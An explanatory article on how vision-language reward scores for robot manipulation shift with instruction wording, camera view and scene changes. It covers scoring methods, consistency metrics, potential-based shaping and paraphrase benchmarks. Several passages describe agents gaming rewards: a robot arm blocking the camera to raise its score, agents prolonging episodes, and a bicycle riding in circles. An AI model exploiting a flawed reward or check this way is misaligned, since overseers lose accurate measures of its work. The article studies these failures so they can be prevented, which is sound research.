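# Sensitivity of vision-language reward scores to task wording, camera viewpoint and scene appearance

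## How a vision-language model scores a robot's work

A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images or video together with text and outputs text, a number or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the content of a picture or sentence). Since about 2022, robotics researchers have used VLMs to score robots' work. They give the model a recording of an attempt and the robot's instruction, and use the output as the score. If the score is a number used to train or rank robots' control programs, researchers call the model a reward model. These scores can change when someone rewords the instruction, moves the camera or dims the lights, even if the robot does the job equally well.

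Suppose an operator types "put the cup on the plate" to a robot arm at a kitchen table, filmed by one camera on a tripod. The arm picks up the cup, carries it across and lets go. The recording of this attempt is an episode (some papers say trajectory or rollout), and the program that chose the arm's movements is the policy. The scorer is a separate model that receives the typed sentence and perhaps eight still frames, one for each second, and outputs a number or the word "yes". It has no coordinates for the cup and no reading from the gripper, so it has to determine from the frames alone whether the cup is standing on the plate or hanging a centimetre above it.

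The alternatives to a VLM scorer are a hand-written rule and a human judge. A rule might give a reward of 1 if the cup's centre lies within three centimetres of the plate's centre and the gripper is open, and 0 otherwise. A simulator can apply this rule because it has the position of every object, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that in real settings such variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Hand-written rewards are also brittle and take a lot of trial and error to tune, according to Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) in *RoboReward*. Human judging is slow. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, cite one comparison of the robot policy OpenVLA with its rivals that took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human labour. Researchers hope that a VLM, which has already learned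 from many images and sentences, can score a new task in a new kitchen without a hand-written rule or a human judge.

### Three forms of score

The **similarity reward** relies on a model such as CLIP, which consists of one encoder for pictures and one for text. CLIP's training pulled the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, who used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid to kneel, take as the reward the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

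$$r(x, w) = \frac{T(w)\cdot V(x)}{\lVert T(w)\rVert \, \lVert V(x)\rVert}$$

*x* is the current camera image and *w* is the instruction; *V(x)* and *T(w)* are their embeddings. The top of the fraction multiplies the embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so that only direction counts. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is highest when both embeddings point the same way. Ideally, it rises as the cup nears the plate. But no fixed value indicates that the task is complete, and a cosine of 0.27 in one kitchen might mean the cup is on the plate, while in another the robot has not started. *Yuheng* (2026), which presents a recent model for estimating progress, lists the lack of a calibrated scale from 0 to 1 among the weaknesses of embedding distances.

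A **success detector** answers yes or no. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) pose the problem as a question about a video clip. For the cup, the question would be "Did the robot successfully put the cup on the plate?" Zhou and colleagues use a single image of the final state and a question such as "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". They first fine-tune the VLM on about 1,000 example images of success and failure, which an operator can collect in under ten minutes. Because a yes alone doesn't show how close the decision was, some methods use the probability that the model assigns to an affirmative word as the score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of TOPReward, where the word is "true".

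A **progress score** estimates how far the task has advanced. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. Frame *t* of an expert demonstration with *T* frames has the value *t/T*, so the correct score halfway through a smooth transfer of the cup is 0.5. Lee and colleagues instead score a whole episode from 1 to 5 based on its final state. An arm that moved a spoon and left the cup alone gets 1. A small but insufficient change gets 2, and good progress that misses a major requirement, or several requirements, gets 3. An episode gets 4 if it misses a single minor requirement and 5 if it meets them all.

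Progress is harder to judge than success. An image of a cup in mid-air looks the same whether the robot arm is carrying it to a plate or taking it away, so a model can only tell which from earlier frames. Some methods avoid absolute scores by ranking two moments or two attempts against each other, but most of them still have to convert the ranking into a number before a robot can learn from it.

### What people do with the scores

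Reinforcement learning, which trains a robot by trial and error, needs the most scores. The robot makes an attempt, the VLM scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lee and colleagues compared three forms of score for this purpose in simulation. They fine-tuned a VLM to output a yes-or-no verdict, a continuous progress score or a five-level progress score, then used each to train policies on three manipulation tasks. Policies trained with either progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward, but policies trained with the learned yes-or-no reward did significantly worse.

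Researchers also use scores to filter training data for robots that learn by imitation, which should copy only successful attempts. Ma and colleagues shuffle the frames of an episode, ask the VLM for a completion percentage for each, and check how well the percentages recover the true order. They usually do so for successful attempts but not for failed ones, which are full of repeated and aborted movements. On six simulated two-armed tasks, 71 per cent of the episodes that passed this filter were real successes. When the researchers instead asked the VLM whether each attempt had succeeded, only 33 per cent of the episodes it labelled successful really were, and training on those episodes often made the policy worse.

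A robot can use the score during a job to decide what to do next. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a reasoning model for robots, describes success detection as how a robot chooses between retrying a failed step and moving on. In its example, a blue pen has to go into a black holder, and the model combines several camera views to tell when the pen is in. The successor model sorts each video frame into one of five levels of progress, from 0–20 per cent to 80–100 per cent, so that a robot can repeat one failed step without restarting the whole job. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports an accuracy of 57.4 per cent on progress, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five levels.

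Scores are also used to report how well a robot performs. Zhou and colleagues built a station where a robot attempts a task, a success detector marks the result, and a second policy resets the scene for the next attempt. The station runs around the clock, with about 500 attempts a day, and its output is a success rate. An error in the scoring misleads the people comparing policies but doesn't change the robot's behavior.

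Using VLMs to score robots is a recent practice. Du and colleagues trace the use of CLIP for robot rewards to papers from 2022, and their own success detector followed in March 2023. The early systems borrowed or adapted general-purpose VLMs. Dedicated robot reward models came later, including the RoboReward models of Lee and colleagues and the model in *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which outputs both progress and success for every frame.

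### The same work should get the same score

Du and colleagues had already said informally that a detector that has learned to recognize success at "lift a rubber duck" should also judge "lift a toy duck object" correctly, and should stay reliable if the camera moves or someone adds objects to the scene. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) call the wording part of this requirement "paraphrase invariance" in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*.

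To state the whole of it, let *e* be an episode, in the sense of what physically happened on the table. Let *w* be the instruction and *c* the viewing conditions: where the camera stands, how the light falls, what else is lying around. The scorer computes *s(e, w, c)*. It has **invariance** if

$$s(e, w, c) = s(e, w', c')$$

for every paraphrase *w′* of *w* and every other adequate view *c′* of the same episode. A swap of this sort is an irrelevant change, since it leaves the task and its outcome as they were. Exact equality is a lot to ask of a score with many decimals, so in practice one allows a small tolerance, or asks only that the verdict stay the same.

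A view is adequate if it shows what decides the outcome. If the arm hides the cup, the image lacks that evidence, and a different score is not an error. Ma and colleagues found very low scores for DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings. They inspected the low-scoring episodes and found that in many, the camera missed the robot's motion or had a badly obstructed view of the arm or the objects. Wording can also be ambiguous. "Put the cup to the left of the plate" means one thing from the robot's side of the table and the opposite from across it. Lee and colleagues' labelling rules define left and right from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view. When the camera defines left and right, moving it can change the task, and then the score should change too.

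Invariance is a weaker property than correctness. Let *g(e, w)* be the true score, the one a careful judge who had seen everything would give. It does not depend on the camera and is the same for all paraphrases, so a scorer that always matches *g* is invariant. But a scorer that gives every episode a 5 is also invariant, and its scores are useless. Real models make errors that could be this consistent. In one of Lee and colleagues' recordings, the gripper misses the handle and the drawer stays shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, gives the attempt 5 out of 5. If it gave the same score for every wording and viewpoint, a test of invariance would not detect the error.

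If two scores for the same episode differ by *d*, at least one of them is off by *d*/2 or more, whatever the true score is. So a tester can show that a scorer makes errors without having anyone label the episodes.

### How to read the measures

Suppose that a score of 4 or more counts as success and that the cup ends up on the plate, so the true score is 5. The numbers below are invented.

| Instruction | Camera and scene | Score (1–5) | Verdict | Error |
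|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the cup on the plate" | front camera, daylight | 5 | success | 0 |
| "Set the cup down on the plate" | front camera, daylight | 3 | failure | 2 |
| "Put the cup on the plate" | side camera, daylight | 4 | success | 1 |
| "Put the cup on the plate" | front camera, dim lamp | 5 | success | 0 |

The **mean absolute error** (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and the true score. For *N* scores ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N with true values g₁, …, g_N it is

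$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat{s}_i - g_i \rvert$$

and zero is perfect. In the table it comes to (0 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. On a five-level scale, anything below 1 means that the model is within one level of the truth on average, which sounds tolerable. Yet one harmless rewording turned a success into a failure. A benchmark that scores each episode once, in one wording and from one camera, would miss that however low its MAE.

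The **flip rate** is the share of episodes whose verdict switches between success and failure under an irrelevant change. The cup episode flips under rewording but not under the other two changes. If 12 in 100 episodes flip under rewording, the flip rate for wording is 12 per cent. The rate depends on which scores count as success. If success meant a score of 3 or more, the cup episode would not flip at all, and if it meant only a 5, the side camera would flip it as well. The rate also depends on how many variations the tester tries, because an episode with twenty paraphrases has more chances to flip than an episode with two.

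**Spread across views** is the gap between the highest and lowest scores when only the camera differs, here 5 − 4 = 1. Some authors use the standard deviation instead. The spread can reveal that scores depend on the camera even when the verdict stays the same. *MARVL* (2026), a paper on VLM rewards for manipulation, followed an ideal run of a task and switched the camera at random every five steps. The raw reward should have climbed steadily, but it fluctuated drastically with each change of view.

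**Rank correlation** measures only how well scores put things in the right order. It runs from −1 for the reverse order, through about 0 for no relation, to 1 for a perfect match. Ma and colleagues compute it between each frame's predicted progress and its true place in time. On recordings from RT-1, a set of robot demonstrations, their method reaches 0.74, while the same VLM questioned about one frame at a time gets −0.08, which is no better than chance. For rankings of whole attempts, Liang and colleagues use a version called Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With no ties, a value of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

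This measure can mislead in two ways. First, a VLM can get a high value on successful demonstrations just by outputting rising numbers. When Ma and colleagues left the frames in their original order, the VLM tended to do this for good and bad attempts alike, so they shuffle the frames. Second, the measure depends only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. If four moments of the cup episode score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95 from the front, and 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the side, both sequences have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with time. But a robot that waits for a score of 0.9 before it moves on will finish the job under the front camera, while under the side camera it will keep trying to put down a cup that is already on the plate.

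## Why a score can move when the task has not changed, and when that matters

A similarity reward uses an embedding of the whole image. The tablecloth, the shadows and the camera angle affect that embedding along with the cup and the plate, so a change anywhere in the image can change the reward.

To see how, split the image embedding into a part of length *a* that points the same way as the instruction's embedding, and a part of length *b* at right angles to it, which holds whatever in the picture has nothing to do with the instruction. The cosine is then

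$$r = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.95, the reward is 0.30. If someone puts a fruit bowl on the table and *b* rises to 1.2, the reward falls by a fifth to 0.24, although the cup has not moved and *a* is the same. In a real embedding, *a* would probably shift too, since a bowl of fruit looks more like a cup on a plate than bare wood does. The irrelevant part can also be larger than the relevant one. In *MARVL*, images of five simulated tasks fell into groups by camera viewpoint, not by task.

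Rewording the instruction moves the other vector. If both embeddings have length 1, the score changes by

$$V(x)\cdot\big(T(w') - T(w)\big)$$

CLIP is trained to match captions to images, but not to give paraphrases identical embeddings. The embedding of "set the cup down on the plate" should therefore be close to that of "put the cup on the plate", but not the same. The resulting change in score also depends on the image *x*, so a paraphrase can raise the score of one image, lower that of another and reverse their order. A VLM that answers questions in text instead of computing a cosine can also respond differently to a paraphrase, because nothing in its design forces it to give the same answer to both wordings.

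Some rewordings change the task itself. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used small VLMs to help train simulated robots, and corrected the description of one kitchen task to specify the top left burner. A scorer that accepts the top right burner is wrong under the corrected description, but not under one that doesn't specify left or right. A tester has to check that both descriptions specify the same task before counting a changed score as a fault.

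### Lost evidence and misused evidence

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image. In the simplest camera model, a point *X* metres to the side, *Y* metres up and *Z* metres away appears at position (*fX/Z*, *fY/Z*) in the image, where *f* is the focal length. Doubling all three distances leaves the point on the same pixel. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a cube resting on another cube can look the same from the front as a cube standing behind it. A gripper that moves straight along the camera's line of sight hardly moves in the image.

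If success and failure produce identical final images, a scorer that sees only the final image must give both the same score. The correct scores are 1 and 0, so its two errors add up to at least 1, however it is trained. Earlier frames may distinguish the two outcomes, for instance if they show the gripper lowering one cube onto the other.

In other cases the images contain what the scorer needs, but its output changes anyway. For example, Müller and Kudenko asked a VLM called Ovis2 which of two images was closer to the goal, and showed it every pair in both orders. Both orders contain the same evidence, so a consistent model would choose the second image half the time. Ovis2 chose it at least 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks of one simulated benchmark. Its accuracy there was between 48 and 59 per cent, while always choosing the first image would have given 49.5 per cent. Another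 camera might have made the comparison easier, but it would not have removed the preference for the second image.

When the image lacks evidence the model needs, the remedy is to capture that evidence by adding a second camera, moving the first, or waiting until the arm is out of the way. Telling the model where the camera is can help it interpret an ambiguous image but, as Tu and colleagues point out, cannot recover what the arm hides. A model that misuses evidence it can see needs to be replaced or used differently, for example by training on more varied scenes, averaging scores over both image orders or several paraphrases, or recalibrating the scores for each camera.

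Training a scorer to give the same output for different views can make it worse when one view hides the evidence. For example, if it is trained to score a clear view the same as one in which the arm hides the cup, it can learn to ignore what the clear view shows. Tu and colleagues note that agreement between views does not show that either contains the evidence needed. A rough check is to show the same frames to a careful person. If the person can't tell whether the cup is on the plate, better training is unlikely to help. Müller and Kudenko suspect that some of their VLM's errors come from missing visual evidence, because they computed the correct answers from the objects' true 3D positions, while the VLM had only 2D images from one fixed camera.

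### Which shifts change the result

Suppose two cameras film the same attempts, and the score from camera B is always 0.8 times the score from camera A, plus 0.1. An attempt that scores 0.9 under A scores 0.82 under B, and one that scores 0.6 under A scores 0.58 under B. The ranking stays the same, so the rank correlation between the cameras is 1. But if a score of 0.85 or more counts as success, the first attempt succeeds under A and fails under B. An attempt would need about 0.94 under A to pass under B. Someone who has measured the relation between the two scores can easily fix this by lowering B's threshold to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.78.

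Rankings can be wrong when different cameras film the attempts. An attempt that would score 0.95 from camera A scores 0.86 from camera B, so it ranks below an attempt that scores 0.88 from camera A. With these scores, someone comparing robots in two kitchens, each with its own camera, would pick the wrong robot.

For reinforcement learning the relevant quantity is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. The algorithm usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step it lies in the future. For an episode of *H* steps with rewards *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on, the return is

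$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

Now replace every reward *r* with *kr + m*, where *k* is positive. The new return is

$$G' = kG + m\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

If every episode has the same length, the last term is the same for every policy. For camera B, with 50 steps and γ = 0.99, it is 3.95. Multiplying every return by 0.8 and adding this constant doesn't change which return is largest, so the best policy under camera A is also the best under camera B. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) mentions this as a familiar result from utility theory. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that scaling rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged however the environment responds to the robot's actions.

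The result covers only linear relations between the cameras' scores. Suppose one policy scores 0.5 and 0.5 over two steps and another scores 0.1 and 0.8, so the first has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. If the scores from a second camera are the squares of these, the totals become 0.50 and 0.65, and the second policy ranks higher. Squaring keeps the individual scores in the same order, so even a perfect rank correlation between two cameras does not guarantee that robots trained on their scores learn the same behaviour.

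The other terms in the reward also matter. Some methods that *MARVL* reviews add the VLM's score, times a fixed weight, to a reward for completing the task. Camera B shrinks only the VLM's part, which changes the balance between the two parts just as reducing the weight by a fifth would.

### Episodes that end early

The constant *m* is no longer harmless when the length of an episode depends on what the robot does. Suppose the true reward is 1 when the cup reaches the plate and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at success or after 50 steps. Without discounting, a robot that finishes in 10 steps earns 1, and one that holds the cup over the plate until time runs out earns 0.

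A change of lighting then adds 0.1 to every score. Finishing in 10 steps now earns 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, while hovering for 50 steps earns 5, so the best policy is never to put the cup down. If the lighting instead subtracts 0.1 from every score, a robot that needs 30 steps to finish earns 1 − 3 = −2. If breakage also ends the episode, a robot that knocks the cup off the table at step 3 earns −0.3, which is more than the slower robot earns for succeeding.

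Researchers have observed both effects in adversarial imitation learning, in which a network learns the reward by distinguishing an expert's behaviour from the agent's. As *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains, a reward that is always positive gives agents a bonus for staying alive, while one that is always negative commonly leads agents early in training to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents given positive rewards ran to the time limit in every test environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign.

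A biased reward is easy to miss because it looks excellent on a task that suits the bias. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two tiny tests in which an agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased toward short or long episodes does well on one test and badly on the other.

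The designer of a VLM reward rarely chooses its sign. *MARVL* reports that the rewards from two adapted embedding models, LIV and FuRL, stayed negative throughout an ideal run of a button-pressing task. It also describes the opposite problem, where irrelevant actions get small positive scores because the image generically resembles the instruction, and the robot collects these scores instead of making progress. Fixing the length of episodes removes the incentive to cut them short or drag them out. Müller and Kudenko ran every episode for 500 steps on one benchmark and 280 on the other, even if the robot had already succeeded.

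### Shaping with a potential

One method lets an agent learn from a scorer's progress estimates without depending on their accuracy. It grew out of failures like the following one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides by Klassen (2016), quotes two researchers who taught a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on part of each lap.

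Ng, Harada and Russell's solution, potential-based shaping, makes the robot pay back what it gains whenever it loses ground. It adds a term to the true reward *R*:

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

In this formula, *s* is the state before a step (the positions of the arm, cup and plate) and *s′* is the state after it. The potential φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as a VLM's progress score. The table follows the cup through three steps, first with an accurate φ and then with a badly wrong one. The numbers are invented, γ is 1 for simplicity, and φ is 0 once the episode ends.

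| Step | Accurate φ | Added reward | Inaccurate φ | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 0.1 → 0.4 | +0.3 | 0.1 → 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Carry it to the plate | 0.4 → 0.8 | +0.4 | 0.9 → 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Let go, episode ends | 0.8 → 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 → 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.1 | | −0.1 |

The totals agree because every value in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives in a state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Only the ends remain. With discounting, the sum over *H* steps is

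$$\gamma^H\varphi(s_H) - \varphi(s_0)$$

The robot's behaviour doesn't affect the starting state *s*₀. If φ is 0 at the end, shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the best policy under *R′* is also the best under *R*. This holds whether φ comes from camera A, camera B or a scorer that ranks states in reverse, provided that φ stays fixed. The shift of 0.1 per step that ruined the early-ending episodes also leaves the best policy unchanged when it is applied to φ.

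The potential must be zero when an episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if episodes end in states with arbitrary potentials, the leftover term depends on where the robot stopped, which can change which policy is best. A VLM will not output 0 for an image of a finished task, so the programmer has to replace its score with 0 in the final state.

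Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses φ as its initial estimate of each state's value. An inaccurate φ is therefore like a poor first guess, which experience corrects. The equivalence is exact for learners that keep a table of values, but only approximate for robots that use neural networks.

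Müller and Kudenko tested how much inaccuracy the method tolerates. They trained a model of φ on a VLM's comparisons of image pairs and kept the simulator's true reward for reaching the goal. Then they replaced the VLM with a program that always gave the wrong answer. Learning began more slowly than with no shaping, but the robot still learned to open the door. When they added the output of a similar model to the true reward without the subtraction, it helped on two of five tasks and interfered with learning on the other three.

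The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how the agent learns it. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid with a strip of lava. A potential based on the shortest open path made learning faster than no shaping. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the deaths in lava during early training. When they rewarded progress without the matching deduction, as with the bicycle, none of the 20 agents learned the task. So a camera that distorts φ could still make a robot practise for many extra hours and break some cups, even if the robot ends up with the right behaviour.

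### Where the guarantee stops

Everything above assumes that *R* is correct. In a simulator it is, but on a real table the success signal often comes from another model. In the real-arm experiments in *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), even the success-or-failure reward came from a classifier. If that classifier accepts a cup behind the plate, then putting it there is one of the best policies under *R*, and shaping preserves that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) likewise limits the theorems to methods that add a term to the task reward, and requires a separate proof for methods that replace the task reward with a learned model.

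The basic theorem also assumes that φ depends only on the state. If the camera moves during the episode, the same cup in the same place may have a potential of 0.7 from one camera position and 0.4 from the next. This breaks the assumption, but the conclusion may still hold. Bahrpeyma reviews a later theorem for potentials that change over time, in which the terms still cancel if each moment has the same potential in the step that reaches it and the step that leaves it. The software should therefore score each moment once and use that score for both steps.

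The cancellation fails if the software scores each step as a separate clip. The same frame might score 0.7 at the end of one clip but only 0.4 at the start of the next, because the frames around it show the cup from a different angle. The robot then gains 0.7 and loses only 0.4. If it can keep producing this mismatch through its movements, it can keep collecting reward, like the bicycle riding in circles. Retraining φ during learning raises a similar problem, which Müller and Kudenko address by recomputing both values for every stored step with the newest version of φ.

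### When the robot can change the view

Irrelevant changes do the most harm when the robot can cause them. A lamp that lowers every score by 0.1 affects good and bad policies equally. But the robot's arm can block the camera, push the cup to a spot where it only looks like it is on the plate, or knock the lamp over. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, every arm movement also moves the camera.

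Suppose the reward at each step is the raw progress score and an episode lasts 50 steps. A robot that does the task gets 0.5 per step for 30 steps while it works and 0.9 per step for the remaining 20, for a total of 33. When the arm hides the plate, the scorer outputs 0.7, because in its training data an arm in that position usually meant a nearly finished job. A robot that holds its arm in front of the camera from the start gets 50 × 0.7 = 35. This requires no intent to deceive, because if the arm blocks the view by accident and the score goes up, reinforcement learning will make the blockage more frequent.

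A test on recorded episodes can easily miss the problem. If the arm covered the plate in 1 of 100 recordings, the resulting error hardly affects the average, so the scorer passes with a low mean absolute error. Training then changes the robot's behaviour until the arm covers the plate in most episodes.

Shaping protects against a blocked camera if *R* comes from something the arm can't obscure, such as a pressure sensor under the plate. Blocking the camera raises φ on one step, but the robot loses that gain when the view clears or the episode ends. A success detector that looks only at the last image has no such correction, so the robot can fool it by placing its arm in the right spot in the final frame. A second camera out of the arm's reach can supply the evidence the first one loses. The designer could also give every blocked view a low score, but then the robot would learn to avoid good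 grasps that briefly hide the cup.

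## Tests that reword the instruction

A tester can check a scorer's sensitivity to wording using existing recordings. The model scores an episode under its original instruction, then scores it again under a paraphrase. The frames are identical both times, so the robot arm can't block the view of an object in only one of the runs. The correct score is also the same, so any difference in output comes from either the wording or randomness in the model.

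Using recordings also prevents the rewording from changing what the robot does. Robot policies are sensitive to phrasing too, so a robot that acts on a reworded instruction may do the job worse and deserve a lower score. In a recording, the robot's movements are the same for every wording. Twenty paraphrases also take only a few minutes to write, while a new camera position usually requires a new recording or a simulator.

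### Changed goals and random flips

"Put the mug on the dish" is a fair paraphrase of "put the cup on the plate" if the table holds one cup and one plate. If the table also holds a mug and a soap dish, the sentence describes a different task. Whoever checks the paraphrases therefore has to look at the video as well as the sentences.

Automatic checks often compare only the sentences. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) filtered some of the rewrites in *reWordBench*, a test of reward models for chatbots, by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the embeddings of the old and new text. A filter like this catches rewrites that change the topic, but it would probably accept one that changed "left of the plate" to "right of the plate". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to keep the original meaning, though the ones they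 checked by hand seemed reasonable.

Randomness is the other threat. Many VLMs pick their answers by sampling, so the same question can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. Suppose a model says yes to a borderline episode with probability *p* = 0.9, whatever the wording. Two runs then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p) = 0.18$$

With the original instruction and nine paraphrases, the chance that all ten verdicts agree is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The tester would therefore record a flip about 65 per cent of the time even if wording had no effect.

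Turning off sampling removes most of this noise, because the model then gives its most likely answer every time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* with every model that allows it. With other models, a tester can run the original wording ten times to measure how often the verdicts disagree, and attribute only flips beyond that rate to the rewording.

The result also depends on how one counts changed verdicts. Zhang and colleagues report the share of altered prompts whose verdict matches the baseline verdict, and the share of episodes for which every version gives the same verdict. Their flip rate is the share of episodes for which the verdicts differ. If a tester tries four paraphrases on each of 100 episodes, and each paraphrase flips a different five episodes, 95 per cent of the reworded verdicts match the baseline, but the flip rate is 20 per cent.

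It also matters whether the flips go mostly one way. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues fit a model of the log-odds of a yes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \beta_0 + \beta_k + u_g$$

Here *β*ₖ is the effect of version *k* compared with the baseline, and *u*_g accounts for some episodes being easier to accept than others. A wording with *β*ₖ = −1.1 divides the odds of a yes by about 3. An episode with an 80 per cent chance of a yes (odds of 4 to 1) would drop to 57 per cent (odds of 4 to 3). If the scorer outputs a probability, a lower threshold can correct a uniform shift like this, but not flips in both directions.

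### Paraphrases of real robots' instructions

RoboRMBench, which Jeung and colleagues published in September 2026, applies this design to scorers of real robots. It contains 2,390 recorded trajectories with ground-truth progress labels, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of three kinds: lexical, syntactic and action-goal. The examples here are not from the benchmark. A lexical paraphrase of "put the cup on the plate" replaces words, as in "place the cup on the plate". A syntactic paraphrase rearranges the sentence, as in "onto the plate, put the cup". An action-goal paraphrase presumably replaces the action with the state it should bring about, as in "the cup should end up on the plate".

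Changing only the wording of the instruction could substantially change the predicted progress, and even change whether the same behaviour was judged a success or a failure. This instability was widespread and severe across both proprietary and open-source VLMs, and it grew as the rewrites diverged from the original instruction. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reward models trained specifically on robot trajectories were substantially more stable.

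Two things could explain why scores change more as the wording moves further from the original. A sentence far from the original may use words and structures that the model links less reliably to the picture. It is also more likely to have a slightly different meaning. For example, if the cup was already on the plate and the robot never moved, the result satisfies "the cup should end up on the plate" but arguably not "put the cup on the plate". Jeung and colleagues' verification makes a difference in meaning a less likely explanation for large score changes, but action-goal rewrites still need the closest checking.

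Given the finding about scale, someone with an unstable scorer can't count on the next larger model to fix it. Averaging over paraphrases may help more. If each wording adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of the average over four wordings has a standard deviation of 0.1. But averaging over four wordings takes four times as many model calls and doesn't reduce errors that all four share.

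One way a score can depend on words comes from a failed experiment in *TOPReward* (2026). Instead of the probability of the word "true", the researchers tried using the probability of the instruction itself, given the video. That reward is a sum over the instruction's tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$r_t = \sum_i \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{earlier tokens})$$

It worked less well. The researchers suspect that the model gives a high probability to the name of any object that appears in the video, so if the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" scores well as soon as an apple is in view.

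A sum like this also changes with the choice of synonym. If the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5 and "mug" 0.1, replacing "cup" with "mug" lowers the reward by log 5, or about 1.6, regardless of what the arm does. Longer sentences add more negative terms to the sum. Asking the model for a single verdict on the whole sentence avoids summing over words.

These results seem to conflict with an early experiment by Luo, who found in 2024 that a success detector fine-tuned on robot data was robust to rewording. Both findings may be right. Fine-tuning may explain part of the difference, since Jeung and colleagues also found specialised models more stable than general ones. The measures differ too. If a rewording lowers a progress score from 0.95 to 0.70, the change is large, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would report success both times. A test with mild rewrites would also miss instability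 that appears mainly under divergent ones. Running both kinds of model on the same paraphrases, and recording their probabilities as well as their verdicts, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, Luo's result is weak evidence that an off-the-shelf VLM is robust to the range of wording users type.

### Stable verdicts from models that cannot tell success from failure

Zhang and colleagues built the GridWM-Judge benchmark to distinguish a model that recognises the same outcome however it is presented from one that always gives the same answer. The benchmark uses MiniGrid, a set of simple simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares, picks up keys and opens doors. The VLM receives the goal and a storyboard of key frames, and answers yes or no to whether the agent succeeded. The correct answer comes from the simulator.

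For each successful run, the researchers make a matching failure by changing the world and replaying the same actions. In one environment, they remove the object the agent has to pick up. A good judge should label the original run a success and the altered run a failure. Its verdict should also stay the same when only the presentation changes. To test this, the researchers add a neutral, positive or negative preamble to the question, show the numbered frames in reverse order, or alter the visual style. Unlike paraphrasing, the preamble test keeps the exact wording of the goal and changes only the text around it.

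*GridWM-Judge*, an earlier version of the work, describes VLM verdicts as brittle to harmless changes in wording, order of evidence and rendering. Among the 13 VLMs tested, those that were better at predicting the next frame did not necessarily give more stable verdicts, and could even give less stable ones when the order or appearance of the frames changed. The weaker models gave nearly constant default verdicts, so there was little opportunity for their verdicts to change.

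In the later paper, the researchers showed models the frames either combined in one image or as separate images, and some results were extreme. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, gave the same verdicts both ways. Its perfect consistency score of 1.000 would have ranked it first in a test that measured only changed verdicts, but it accepted only 1 of 18 successful runs. Qwen3-32B made the opposite error with combined images, accepting all 18 successes but rejecting none of the matching failures.

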